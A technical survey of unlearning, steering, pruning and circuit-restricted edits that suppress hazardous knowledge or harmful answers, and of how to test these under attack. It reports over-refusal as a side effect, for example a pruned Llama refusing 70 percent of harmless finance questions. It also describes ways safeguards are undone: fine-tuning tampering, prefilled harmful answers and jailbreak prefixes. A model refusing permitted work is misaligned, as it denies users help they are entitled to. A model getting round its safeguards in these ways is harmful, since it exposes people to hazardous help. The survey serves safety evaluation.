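*GRU* (2025) lowered α from 1,200 to 100 because training was unstable. After RMU, accuracy was 26 percent on hazardous biology and 31 percent on cybersecurity, similar to the original Zephyr results, but MMLU accuracy was only 41 percent, compared with 57 percent originally. The lower α may have contributed to this gap, but the studies may also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of α.

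Shkabrii and colleagues tuned RMU over *c*, the learning rate and, on some benchmarks, α. When the goal was to stop word-for-word reproduction of the MUSE news articles, RMU kept 68 percent of the original utility, while plain gradient ascent kept 83 percent. A loss on internal activations therefore doesn't guarantee a better tradeoff, even with careful tuning.

PINT's answers about forgotten TOFU authors changed as the intervention grew stronger. At a weak setting, the answers were fluent but often still contained the facts. At a moderate setting, many gave plausible false details, though some broke down into fragments. At a strong setting, the model mostly returned nothing.

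### Preventative steering

Fine-tuning can give a model unwanted traits. For instance, training it on wrong medical advice may make it more likely to invent facts in general. Preventative steering is meant to stop this during training.

One method uses persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits such as sycophancy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how developers can obtain one automatically from a written description of the trait. They add the vector to the activations during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards. The method uses an ordinary loss on the output, so it only borders on representation engineering as defined here.

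Adding an unwanted trait's vector to a model's activations during training can reduce how much of the trait the model learns. Suppose that fitting the training data requires activations to move 5 units along the trait's direction. Without the vector, the weights have to learn all 5. If the vector supplies 4, the weights need to learn only 1, and that 1 unit remains when the developer removes the vector. Steering a normally trained model by subtracting 4 units at run time would also leave 1, so any advantage of adding the vector during training must come from how the rest of the model adapts.

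Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up Experiments on Preventative Steering*, found such an advantage. They taught Qwen2.5 7B 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff, which also made it hallucinate more. They then swept the coefficient of each method until hallucination returned to its original level.

| Qwen2.5 7B | Coefficient | Accuracy on the new facts |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | – | 6% |
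| Fine-tuned, no steering | 0 | 93% |
| Preventative steering | 1.25 | 79% |
| Steering at run time | 2.0 | 37% |

Preventative steering left MMLU accuracy intact at every steering strength tested, while run-time steering lowered it substantially. However, preventative steering still lost 14 points on new facts, which MMLU could not have detected. Evaluators should therefore test whatever the fine-tuning was meant to teach.

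### The dispute over its cost

The announcement of the method reported "little-to-no degradation" in capabilities, as measured by MMLU. A reader disputed this, citing the published results for the trait "evil". At a coefficient of 1.0, the trait score fell from about 90 to 50 percent, but MMLU also fell, from about 58 to 50 percent. The model lost roughly a quarter of its margin over guessing, while the trait score fell by less than half. If these approximate readings are right, "little-to-no" understates the capability loss at that setting.

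Later experiments suggest that the loss isn't typical, but they are inconclusive. Chen and Arditi used only Qwen, and the starting score of 58 percent cited in the objection looks more like a Llama model's. In a preliminary test, the developers also added the "evil" vector at a coefficient of 3.0 while training on correct medical advice. The model then scored 72.3 percent on MMLU, compared with 68.8 percent after the same training without the vector and 72.4 percent before training. That test used harmless data, whereas the objection concerned data that induces the trait.

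In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) independently varied steering strength from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.25. They fine-tuned three models, including Llama 3.1 8B, on data that induced sycophancy or hallucination. MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points within any sweep. However, they didn't test the "evil" trait, and they steered only one layer, while Chen and Arditi steered all layers.

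Steering caused only a small loss of capability, but it often had only a small effect on the target trait too. Before steering, the fine-tuned models scored between 89 and 100 percent on that trait.

| Model and trait | Trait score at coefficient 3 | HarmBench attack success, coefficient 0 | HarmBench attack success, coefficient 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, sycophancy | 60% | 20% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, sycophancy | 28% | 8% | 12% |
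| Qwen2.5 14B, sycophancy | 76% | 48% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, hallucination | 77% | 72% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, hallucination | 95% | 61% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, hallucination | 70% | 91% | 6% |

Only the Llama sycophancy result combines a large effect on the target trait with little loss on MMLU. For hallucination, steering reduced harmful compliance far more than it changed the trait itself, probably because the hallucination data had damaged refusal and steering limited that damage. On the larger Qwen model, however, steering against sycophancy raised compliance with unsafe XSTest prompts from 42 to 59 percent. Each data point comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be noise.

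### When a weight change and a steering vector are the same

Preventative steering uses a vector to shape the weights. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines mathematically whether a developer could get the same model by changing only the activations or only the weights. For small changes, intervening on the activations entering a feed-forward block can approximate changes to the block's input weights, but not to its output weights. Intervening after the block can account for changes to the output weights. Intervening after the block's output has joined the residual stream also captures changes in attention.

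The "steering" here is mostly a small trained function that shifts each activation by an amount that depends on the activation itself. An ordinary steering vector is more limited because it shifts every token's activation by the same amount. It matches a weight change exactly only if the weight change does this too, as a change to a bias term does.

Even the more flexible kind can't reproduce every weight change. Suppose a layer outputs *x* + *F*(*x*), where *x* is the input, passed through unchanged, and *F*(*x*) is what the feed-forward block adds. Suppose also that *F*(*x*) is *x* when *x* is positive and 0 otherwise. The original output is then 4 for *x* = 2 and −2 for *x* = −2.

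| Wanted output | At *x* = 2 | At *x* = −2 | What can produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* + 3*F*(*x*) | 8 | −2 | Changing the block's output weight |
| 2(*x* + *F*(*x*)) | 8 | −4 | Steering that rescales the layer's output |
| *x* + *F*(*x*) + 3 | 7 | 1 | A fixed steering vector, or a bias |

The weight change can't alter *x* itself, and the rescaling can't treat *x* and *F*(*x*) differently. Changing the weights inside *F* would give more freedom, but not necessarily enough to reproduce the other rows.

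If a steering vector and a weight change produce the same function, they have the same target effect and capability loss, so they sit at the same point on the tradeoff frontier. If they produce different functions, neither method's frontier is necessarily better. For example, RMU requires a large shift in activations on hazardous text and none on other text. A fixed vector can't do this because it applies the same shift to every input, but a gate that applies steering only to certain inputs can come closer.

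Training every weight and a bias can in principle do at least as well as training only a fixed vector, but training may not find the better solution. Adila and colleagues measured accuracy on ordinary tasks, not safety or side effects. After training on each of six tasks, models with one trained vector per layer scored on average 1.7 to 4.7 points below full fine-tuning, depending on the model. The more flexible kind of steering came within 0.9 points of full fine-tuning. Training weights and activations together helped little at first because both learned nearly the same change. Forcing the two changes into different directions improved some results by up to 3.8 percent.

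## Circuit ablation and pruning

Ablation and pruning disable parts of a model instead of adjusting them. A part can be a connection between two components, a neuron (one of the numbers computed inside a block) or a single weight. The developer scores each part by how much a behaviour depends on it, then disables the parts with the highest scores. Disabling more parts makes the intervention stronger.

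### What replaces a removed part

Later layers still need an input where the removed part's output used to be. Zero ablation supplies 0, and mean ablation supplies the part's average output. If *z* is the output and μ its average, the average squared change is

zero ablation: average of *z*² = variance of *z* + μ²

mean ablation: average of (*z* − μ)² = variance of *z*

Suppose a neuron outputs 9, 10 and 11 on three texts. Zero ablation, which replaces each output with 0, causes an average squared change of 100.7. Mean ablation, which replaces each output with the average of 10, causes a change of only 0.7. Later layers learned to work with a value near 10, so zero ablation removes a constant they rely on as well as the small variation that carries information. The damage measured by a capability test may then have little to do with the target behaviour.

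Mean ablation isn't always gentler than zero ablation. If a neuron outputs 0 on nine texts and 10 on a tenth, its mean is 1, so zero ablation changes its output only on the tenth text, while mean ablation changes it on all ten. If a neuron outputs 0 half the time and 10 the other half, mean ablation sets it to 5, a value it never produces. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, point out that neurons in feed-forward blocks mostly rest at zero, but some attention neurons don't. Zero is therefore a more natural replacement for feed-forward neurons than for attention neurons, and a report should state which replacement it used.

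### Cutting connections to reduce toxic text

In 2023, Li, Davies and Nadeau penalized each edge cut from GPT-2 Small, increasing the penalty during training to keep the final number of cuts small. They cut 12 edges with zero ablation and 84 with mean ablation. They compared both versions with fine-tuning the whole model to do badly on toxic text and well on ordinary text. A classifier scored the toxicity of the models' continuations of toxic comments from 0 to 1. Lower is better in every column.

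| Version | Toxicity, all prompts | Toxicity, worst prompts | Loss on ordinary text | Loss on ordinary text after a toxic passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.453 | 0.944 | 4.264 | 4.617 |
| 12 edges, zero ablation | 0.328 | 0.567 | 4.280 | 4.623 |
| 84 edges, mean ablation | 0.280 | 0.441 | 4.180 | 4.515 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.009 | 0.008 | 4.240 | 7.402 |

Cutting edges did almost no measurable damage but left considerable toxicity. Fine-tuning nearly eliminated the toxicity and seemed to do no damage on ordinary text. But when ordinary text followed a toxic passage, the fine-tuned model's perplexity on the ordinary text was 16 times the original model's.

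The version with 84 cuts did better than the version with 12 in every column. This doesn't prove that mean ablation is better, because the 84-cut version also cut seven times as many edges and weighted toxic text differently in the loss. Both versions wrote less toxic text than before. Training was also meant to make existing toxic comments less probable, but the loss on those comments barely changed, going from 4.95 to 5.03 in one version and 4.90 in the other.

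### Removing neurons by a ratio of importance

Pochinkov and Schoots tried to remove the ability to write code while keeping the ability to predict general text. They scored each neuron by

score = importance on the forget set / (importance on the retain set + ε)

where importance is the average absolute activation and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. A neuron with averages of 0.6 on code and 0.2 on general text scores about 3. It goes before a neuron with averages of 2 and 1, which scores about 2, even though the second neuron is more active on code.

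The researchers removed 2 percent of the feed-forward neurons at a time and recomputed the scores after each step, because the remaining parts of a model sometimes take over the work of those removed. In Meta's OPT-6.7B, accuracy on code had fallen by about 35 percent when next-token accuracy on general text had fallen by 5 percent, and by about 80 percent when general accuracy had fallen by 20 percent. Code accuracy therefore fell by about 7 percent for each of the first 5 percent lost on general text, and by about 3 percent for each of the next 15.

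The frontier also depended on which neurons were pruned and how similar the two abilities were. In the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model, the largest gap between the two accuracy losses was 59.6 points with feed-forward pruning and 28.4 with attention pruning. In Pythia 1.4B, the two gaps were almost equal. Python was harder to separate from other programming languages than code was from general text.

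### Pruning weights that help produce harmful answers

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, pruned single weights. They collected harmful responses from a copy of each model with its refusals disabled, and scored every weight *w* by

score = *w* × ∂*L*/∂*w*

where *L* is the loss on those responses. Setting *w* to zero changes the loss by roughly minus this score. If *w* is 0.5 and the gradient is −0.2, the score is −0.1, so removing the weight raises the loss by about 0.1 and makes the harmful response less probable. Orgad and colleagues pruned the weights with the most negative scores, but spared any that also ranked high, in absolute value, on ordinary instructions.

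They removed only 0.0005 to 0.001 percent of the weights, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion. To get past refusals when measuring harmfulness, they wrote the start of a harmful answer and had the model continue it.

| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B, before | After | Qwen2.5 14B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of responses (0 to 1) | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 68% | 64% | 69% | 65% |
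| Average of reasoning and language tests | 63% | 58% | 66% | 62% |
| Perplexity | 6.8 | 7.1 | 5.2 | 5.6 |

Pruning random weights of similar size in the same places changed neither harmfulness nor ability. Targeted pruning removed nearly all the harmful output with a moderate loss of ability, but every accuracy loss in the table would exceed a 3-point limit.

Among general capabilities, instruction following declined the most, and the pruned models also refused more requests. Llama's refusal rate on harmless personal finance questions rose from 2.3 to 70.1 percent. Qwen 14B still answered most of these questions but began 73 percent of its responses with an apology. When asked to explain why a request was harmful, Qwen refused 1 percent of the time before pruning and 99 percent afterwards. It could still give a fairly good explanation if the researchers wrote the first few words, so pruning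 had not removed the ability.

Orgad and colleagues also varied the number of weights removed. When the loss of TriviaQA accuracy was limited to 5 points, pruning reduced harmfulness by up to 92 percent in the safety-trained Llama 3.1 8B, but by only 48 percent in the version without that training. Safety training apparently makes the weights behind harmful answers easier to separate from the rest. Factual knowledge was not separable in this way, since pruning the weights that mattered most for TriviaQA reduced accuracy and harmfulness roughly in proportion.

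### Why small overlap doesn't guarantee small side effects

The same study located the weights for four abilities: producing harmful answers, refusing harmful requests, explaining why they are harmful and detecting that they are. To compare two sets of weights, it used the Jaccard index:

Jaccard index = weights in both sets / weights in at least one set

Two sets of 1,000 weights that share 60 have an index of 60 / 1,940, or 0.031. Every pair of abilities had an index below 0.033.

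Pruning one ability still damaged others. When Orgad and colleagues removed the explanation weights from Llama, the quality of its explanations fell from 4.6 to 1.2 out of 5, and the share of harmful requests the model labelled as harmful fell from 99 to 17 percent. Its accuracy on TriviaQA hardly changed.

Pruning could not remove Llama's ability to detect harm without severely damaging the model. Pruning more of the detection weights made harm detection, TriviaQA accuracy and the coherence of the model's writing decline together and then collapse. In Qwen 14B, pruning also damaged other abilities. It stopped the model from labelling any harmful request as harmful and lowered TriviaQA accuracy by only 3 points, but the average score on reasoning and language tests fell from 66 to 51 percent.

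An index of 0.03 is also less small than it looks. Two random sets, each holding 0.001 percent of a model's weights, would have an expected index of about 0.000005. More importantly, the index compares only the top-ranked parts for each ability, and a part can matter to an ability without being among them. In this invented example, three neurons contribute to two abilities:

| Neuron | Contribution to writing fraud instructions | Contribution to giving financial advice |
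|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 5 |

The top-ranked neuron is A for fraud and C for advice, so the two top-ranked sets don't overlap. But removing A takes away 60 percent of the contributions to fraud and 40 percent of those to advice. Under Pochinkov and Schoots's ratio, B would be removed first, which takes away 30 percent of the contributions to fraud and 10 percent of those to advice. Removing A as well brings the totals to 90 and 50 percent.

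These figures assume that the neurons work independently. Suppose instead that C sits in a later layer and becomes active only when B is active. Removing B then deactivates C too, which raises the loss of financial advice from 10 to 60 percent but the loss of fraud ability only from 30 to 40 percent. A score based on each neuron's own activations misses this dependence. A gradient-based score includes effects on later layers, but only as a linear estimate for one weight at a time, which can be far off when thousands of weights are removed together. Researchers therefore have to measure side effects on the pruned model.

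### Restricting an edit to a circuit

Researchers can also use a circuit to choose where to edit a model, rather than what to remove. Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) did this in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal* to make models refuse a chosen category of request.

They ran the model on each harmful prompt twice, once followed by the opening of a refusal and once by the opening of a compliant answer. For each number that a feed-forward block adds to the residual stream, they estimated how much the next-token probabilities in the first run would change if that number were replaced with its value from the second run. The circuit consisted of the 15 or 20 percent of these numbers with the largest effects, and the weights that produce them make up less than 5 percent of the model.

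They then fine-tuned two copies of the model, one on refusals (θ<sup>+</sup>) and one on compliant openings (θ<sup>−</sup>), and set the gradient to zero outside the circuit so that no other weight could move. The edited model has the weights

θ′ = θ<sub>0</sub> + α(θ<sup>+</sup> − θ<sup>−</sup>)

where θ<sub>0</sub> are the original weights and α is the intervention strength. They chose the α that gave the most refusals of harmful requests while keeping refusals of harmless ones below 10 percent, or 15 percent for health and legal advice.

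The tests covered six Llama and Gemma models and five categories (crime, hate, health, legal and sexual content), with one cell for each of the 30 model-category pairs. The table shows the crime results for Llama 3.1 8B and the number of cells in which each method refused at most 10 percent of harmless prompts.

| Method | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Cells within the 10% cap |
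|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 42.2% | 1.2% | 30 |
| Plain activation steering | 84.6% | 25.0% | 0 |
| Conditional steering (CAST) | 81.8% | 1.8% | at least 17 |
| Weight edit without the circuit | 86.0% | 15.4% | at least 19 |
| Weight edit within the circuit | 83.6% | 2.6% | 23 |

Fine-tuning on refusals alone also failed in all 30 cells, because the models then refused between 18.6 and 99.2 percent of harmless prompts.

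The unmodified models pass in every cell, so the count means little without the refusal rates for harmful requests. Restricting the edit to the circuit improved both measures in at least 8 cells. In 3 others, it worsened one measure and did not improve the other. In most of the rest, one version of the edit produced more refusals of harmful requests and the other produced fewer refusals of harmless ones. For health advice on Llama 3.2 3B, CAST did better on both measures than the method of Kasliwal and colleagues, refusing 28.8 percent of harmful requests and 0.2 percent of harmless ones, compared with 24.2 and 8.4 percent. This is an exception to their conclusion that their method dominates its rivals.

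Unequal tuning probably explains some of the other differences. The researchers chose the strength of plain steering to maximise refusals of harmful prompts, without limiting over-refusal, so its result of zero is little evidence of how a weaker vector would perform. They also tested refusal fine-tuning only at the end of training.

To test whether the choice of circuit matters, a control experiment applied the same edit to the lowest-ranked parts, with the same training and α. On Llama 3.1 8B, the refusal rate for harmful requests was 20 points lower on average than when the circuit was edited. But refusals of harmless requests also fell, so part of the gap may be due to a weaker edit. A sweep of α for both sets would have settled the question. On Gemma 3 4B, editing the lowest-ranked parts worked nearly as well, at 65 percent compared with 69 percent for the circuit. The evidence that the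 circuit itself improves the frontier is therefore fairly good for Llama and weak for Gemma.

On these two models, MMLU scores stayed within 1.5 points of the original and GSM8K scores within 2.5. Instruction following declined more, as it did after pruning. Llama's IFEval score fell from 73.9 to 65.4 percent after the edit for sexual content. Each result comes from a single training run. Kasliwal and colleagues also list two values of the edit strength α, 3.0 and 0.7, for the same crime results on Llama 3.1 8B, so anyone repeating the edit should sweep α again.

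The edits also affected requests outside their intended category. On Llama, the circuits for different categories overlapped, with an average pairwise Jaccard index of 0.57, compared with about 0.11 for random sets of the same size. After the edit for crime, the model's refusal rate for sexual content requests in SORRY-Bench, a separate set of unsafe requests, rose from 60 to 95 percent. This would help a developer who wants more refusals in general, but it is a side effect for one who needs to block a single category.

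## Testing a finished intervention under attack

A frontier shows what an intervention does when nobody is trying to undo it. To measure how much of the target effect survives an attack, the evaluator freezes the operating point that passed the held-out test and then attacks the model. If a developer adjusts the intervention after seeing an attack succeed, that attack has influenced the new version, so the adjusted model needs to be tested with new attacks as well as new questions.

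Robustness is easiest to read as a share:

share of the target effect left = (original score − score after attack) / (original score − score before attack)

The score here is accuracy on hazardous questions or the rate of harmful compliance. If unlearning lowers accuracy from 70 to 30 percent and an attack raises it back to 60 percent, 25 percent of the effect remains, because (70 − 60) / (70 − 30) = 0.25.

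The evaluator should also attack the unmodified model, because some attacks raise its score too. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that the best prompt attack raised the unmodified model's accuracy on hazardous biology from 70 to 75 percent.

### What an attacker can change

| Attack | What changes | How to state the budget | Who can do it to a hosted model |
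|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The request, reworded by a person or an automated search | Number of attempts or model runs | Any user |
| Activations | The numbers inside the model while it runs | Size of the change, number of search steps | Only the provider |
| Pruning or rounding | The weights, some of which become zero or lose digits | Share of weights removed, or digits kept | Only the provider |
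| Fine-tuning on harmless text | The weights | Number of examples and training steps | Customers of a fine-tuning service |
| Fine-tuning on related or harmful text | The weights | Number of examples and training steps | Customers whose data passes the provider's checks |

Once a developer publishes the weights of a model, anyone can do all five to it, and the developer can't repair the copies that people have downloaded. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore requires any safeguard built into an open-weight model to survive adversarial fine-tuning. It also notes that no unlearning method can stop an attacker from putting the missing knowledge in the prompt if they have it from elsewhere.

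In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026), 200 steps of fine-tuning restored nearly all the hazardous biology knowledge that several methods had removed. For the older methods, training on Wikipedia text was enough to restore it. A provider that keeps the weights private can easily add the unlearning update to them again after each customer's fine-tuning run.

Such tests are still rare. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model whose developer was known to have published results from adversarial fine-tuning before release.

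### The attack budget, and capability after the attack

A robustness result holds only for attacks no stronger than those tested. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) applied six defences against harmful fine-tuning to each of four models and attacked every defended model at three learning rates. Each attack made three passes through 9,000 harmful examples, and they measured the model at 21 points along the way. In all 72 runs, the defended model ended more harmful than it began, by an average of 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. On Llama 3.1 8B at the highest learning rate, the defended models' final harmfulness was within 0.013 of the undefended model's. The one clear exception was a defence called VAA, which kept harmfulness low on Zephyr 7B throughout.

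An evaluator who stopped early would have reported several of these defences as successful. It is better to plot the score against attack length and continue the attack until the curve flattens.

The evaluator also has to repeat the capability tests after the attack, because an attack can break the model. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TAMPERBENCH*, searched for the fine-tuning settings that made Qwen3-8B most compliant with harmful requests. When they set no limit on damage to the model, the settings they found lowered its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from 59 to 18 percent. A model in that state may agree to help with a crime but give useless advice. Some defences are meant to produce this outcome, so the capability score after the attack is their main result. The problem is smaller for multiple-choice tests of hazardous knowledge, since a broken model would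 score near chance.

### Eight unlearning methods and eleven attacks

Che and colleagues used eight methods to make Llama 3 8B unlearn hazardous biology. They saved each model at eight evenly spaced points in training, which amounts to a sweep of intervention strength. One more model, published by the developers of TAR, brought the total to 65. They attacked each model in eleven ways: five with prompts, two through activations, one by pruning and three by fine-tuning. Every prompt attack had to use a single text that worked across all questions, so that it would draw out knowledge instead of forcing a particular answer.

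They summarise each model before the attacks with an unlearning score:

score = (fall in hazardous accuracy − fall in utility) / (original hazardous accuracy − chance)

utility = ¼ MMLU + ¼ AGIEval + ½ MT-Bench

AGIEval is another multiple-choice test. The MT-Bench grade is divided by 10. The original model scores 0, and a model with chance accuracy on the hazardous questions and no loss elsewhere scores 1.

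| Model | Hazardous biology | MMLU | AGIEval | MT-Bench | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.27 |

For rerouting, the score is (0.44 − 0.01) / 0.45 = 0.96. For TAR, it is (0.42 − 0.38) / 0.45 = 0.09. Rerouting's small loss on MMLU doesn't affect its score because an equal gain on AGIEval offsets it. TAR's low score comes almost entirely from MT-Bench, the only one of the three tests in which the model writes its own answers. If utility were the average of MMLU and AGIEval alone, TAR would score 0.71.

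The next table lists the highest-scoring saved model for each method. RepNoise pushes activations on harmful text towards random noise, ELM trains the model to write as if it lacked the knowledge, and PB&J removes selected directions from the activations. "RMU, hardened" is RMU trained while an opponent disturbs the activations.

| Method | Unlearning score | Hazardous accuracy | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack | Effect left after tampering |
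|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerouting | 0.96 | 26% | 28% | 66% | 9% |
| ELM | 0.95 | 24% | 38% | 71% | none |
| PB&J | 0.85 | 31% | 32% | 64% | 15% |
| RMU | 0.84 | 26% | 34% | 57% | 30% |
| RepNoise | 0.78 | 29% | 30% | 65% | 12% |
| RMU, hardened | 0.73 | 32% | 39% | 64% | 16% |
| Gradient difference | 0.17 | 25% | 27% | 67% | 7% |
| TAR | 0.09 | 28% | 29% | 36% | 81% |

Rerouting has the best score, and prompt attacks recover almost none of the suppressed capability, but tampering restores it to 66 percent, close to its original level. TAR keeps most of its effect under tampering but leaves the model barely able to hold a conversation. Gradient difference makes the model just as dysfluent without making it robust, so damaging a model does not reliably protect it against attack.

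Methods with higher unlearning scores tended to be slightly less robust to tampering. The rank correlation between unlearning score and accuracy after tampering is +0.44, or +0.58 without the two dysfluent models, whereas it would be negative if high scores predicted robustness. Che and colleagues don't report these correlations, which are calculated from their table. Neither is significant at the usual 5 percent level, which would require a correlation of about 0.74 with eight methods and about 0.89 with six. The table therefore gives no reason to expect robustness from a good score, but it can't establish that good scores are a warning sign.

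Among the fluent models, RMU held up best, but at 57 percent it had still regained about 70 percent of the original model's margin over guessing. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) cites this work as placing RMU at or near the frontier of effectiveness and robustness for unlearning, and uses RMU as the baseline. The paper's alternative, leaving medical text out of the original training, was up to ten times as robust to fine-tuning in models of 1.8 billion parameters.

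Che and colleagues describe the fine-tuning attacks as taking at most 16 steps and 128 examples, although their appendix lists some with 50 steps and 400 examples. For six of the eight methods, one step of fine-tuning on 64 excerpts from harmless biology papers raised accuracy on hazardous questions by more than 25 points. The model can hardly have learned that much from so little harmless text, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

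### How far one attack predicts another

Nobody can run every attack, so it matters whether the result of one helps predict the results of others. Che and colleagues compared the rise in accuracy under each attack across all 65 models. Results from the five prompt attacks were strongly correlated (0.78 to 0.97), so running a second or third prompt attack of a familiar type adds little information. Results from the tampering attacks were less correlated with each other and with those from the prompt attacks. Three underlying patterns accounted for 89 percent of the variation across all eleven attacks.

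Each model was attacked with prompts and with two kinds of fine-tuning, one that updated all the weights and one that trained only small additions to them. For 64 of the 65 models, the better fine-tuning attack did at least as well as the best prompt attack. The UK AI Security Institute then contributed a prompt attack that most of the team had no access to, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models. A provider whose users can only send prompts can therefore use a short fine-tuning run as a cautious estimate of what prompts might achieve. The estimate can still be too low, as it was for the other five models. The 65 models are also not independent, because most are stages of the same eight training runs.

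Che and colleagues also used attacks on the WMDP questions to predict results on a different test, the Institute's own test of dangerous biology, but most of the relationships were weak. An evaluator who cares about several hazardous abilities therefore has to run attacks for each of them. Che and colleagues found similar results in nine published models, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply with them. All eight refusing models were vulnerable, and on each of them fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompt. The compliant model was the exception. Nine models were too few to show whether the success of one kind of attack predicts the success of the other.

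### TAR: training against simulated attacks

TAR stands for tampering attack resistance. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, start from a model that has already been through ordinary unlearning. At each training step they fine-tune a copy of it, as an attacker would, and measure how well the attack worked. They then change the weights of the model itself so that the next attack works less well. The loss is

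*L* = λ<sub>TR</sub> × (average of *L*<sub>TR</sub> over the attacked copies) + λ<sub>r</sub>*L*<sub>r</sub>

where *L*<sub>r</sub> protects the retain set, as in other unlearning methods. Working out exactly how each weight affects the end of a simulated attack would be very expensive, so Tamirisa and colleagues apply the attacked copy's gradient directly to the model's own weights.

How well the method works depends heavily on the choice of *L*<sub>TR</sub>. When it rewarded a high prediction loss for the attacker, the model learned to make that loss rise sharply in the first few steps of an attack, but the attacker then recovered. Rewarding uncertainty instead, by pushing the attacked copy to spread its probability evenly over the possible tokens, eventually blocked the simulated attacks from beginning to end.

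Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR against 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. Averaged over these attacks, accuracy on hazardous biology was 35.2 percent for TAR and 64.9 percent for RMU. TAR reduced retained knowledge from 67.3 to 54.7 percent, while RMU reduced it to 65.8 percent. Raising λ<sub>TR</sub> should make the intervention stronger, but the published comparison has only one setting per subject, so it doesn't show how retained knowledge changes with strength.

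TAR's developers point out that a model overwritten with noise would resist tampering perfectly and be useless. But their capability test for unlearning was multiple choice, so it could not have detected the loss of fluency that Che and colleagues found. Most of Che and colleagues' TAR models came from a shorter training run with shorter simulated attacks, which might explain some of the difference. However, Che and colleagues also tested the model that TAR's developers had published, and the best of the nine TAR models still scored only 0.09.

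The robustness of TAR and RepNoise is also in doubt. According to Zloczower and colleagues, Qi and colleagues had earlier repeated the attacks on both methods with different random seeds, training software or data, and overturned the original conclusions.

The same tradeoff between robustness and capability appears in models that also take images. In *Rethinking Supervision Targets for Multimodal LLM Unlearning* (2026), attempts to recover private information succeeded only 8.8 percent of the time against the most robust method, but that method's average score on two general tests dropped to 35.1. The study ranks methods by the harmonic mean of robustness and capability, and a less robust method ranked first.

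### Defences under tuned attacks

An attack with badly chosen settings makes any defence look good, so Hossain and colleagues tune the attack separately for each model. For each fine-tuning attack, they try 40 settings and, to limit capability loss, discard those that lower the model's MMLU-Pro score by more than 10 percent of its value before the attack. They keep the most harmful of the rest. They applied nine attacks to 21 models and graded the harmfulness of the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1. Every model scored at least 0.74 under at least one attack.

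Five of the 21 models were published versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct with added defences, including rerouting. Most had a worst-case harmfulness score close to the undefended model's 0.88. CRL, which extends rerouting by grouping the activations of harmful prompts together, reached 0.87. It helped only against fine-tuning on harmless text, where average harmfulness was 0.26 instead of 0.35. TAR had the lowest worst-case score of the five, 0.12 below the undefended model's, but its MMLU-Pro accuracy before any attack was 18 percent, compared with about 45 percent for the undefended model. Part of this gap came from answers in the wrong format, but accuracy was still 24 percent when a language model graded the answers on content.

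Hossain and colleagues then built seven defences themselves and applied them to three models. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama 3 8B Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD left average harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended level on the two instruction-tuned models. CTRL and T-Vaccine cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro accuracy to between 7 and 9 percent, and the models were still harmful after the attacks. The ranking therefore has no winner, since even TAR, which comes first on harmfulness, would have been rejected in its published version by a developer with any reasonable capability-loss budget before its robustness was tested.

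The 10 percent limit is relative to the starting score, so it is less strict for a damaged model. An attacker who starts from 45 percent has to keep at least 40.5, but one who starts from TAR's 18 percent has to keep only 16.2. MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so a model at 8 percent is already below chance and has no measured capability left for the limit to protect. An absolute floor based on the undefended model's score would avoid this. The capability test also had only 560 questions, so a fall from 45 to 40.5 percent is a difference of about 25 correct answers.

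Another experiment shows how much a defence's measured success depends on the attack budget. Hossain and colleagues tuned Booster against a weak attack, with at most 64 steps and 2 percent harmful data. On Qwen3-8B, this lowered harmfulness after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full attack, every version of the defence, tuned or not, ended at 0.82 or higher.

### Steering that looks safe until someone attacks it

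With steering, an attack can expose damage to a behaviour the developer meant to protect, even while the target effect holds. Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, steered four models to refuse fewer harmless requests, using five methods. They chose the strength that best separated harmless requests from harmful ones on validation data, and built the vectors to preserve refusal of harmful requests. They then put 25 known jailbreak texts in front of 100 harmful requests. These are some of the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

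| Method | Harmless look-alikes answered | MMLU | Safety, plain harmful requests | Safety, with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 84% | 55% | 97% | 55% |
| Difference of averages | 92% | 48% | 93% | 27% |
| Linear probe | 94% | 55% | 87% | 25% |
| Partial orthogonalisation | 93% | 54% | 94% | 30% |

A linear probe is a simple classifier whose weights serve as the steering vector. Partial orthogonalisation removes the vector's component along the direction for justified refusals. Both methods left MMLU scores almost unchanged, and school mathematics scores improved slightly. Partial orthogonalisation lost only 3 points of safety on plain harmful requests, but 25 points on requests with jailbreaks.

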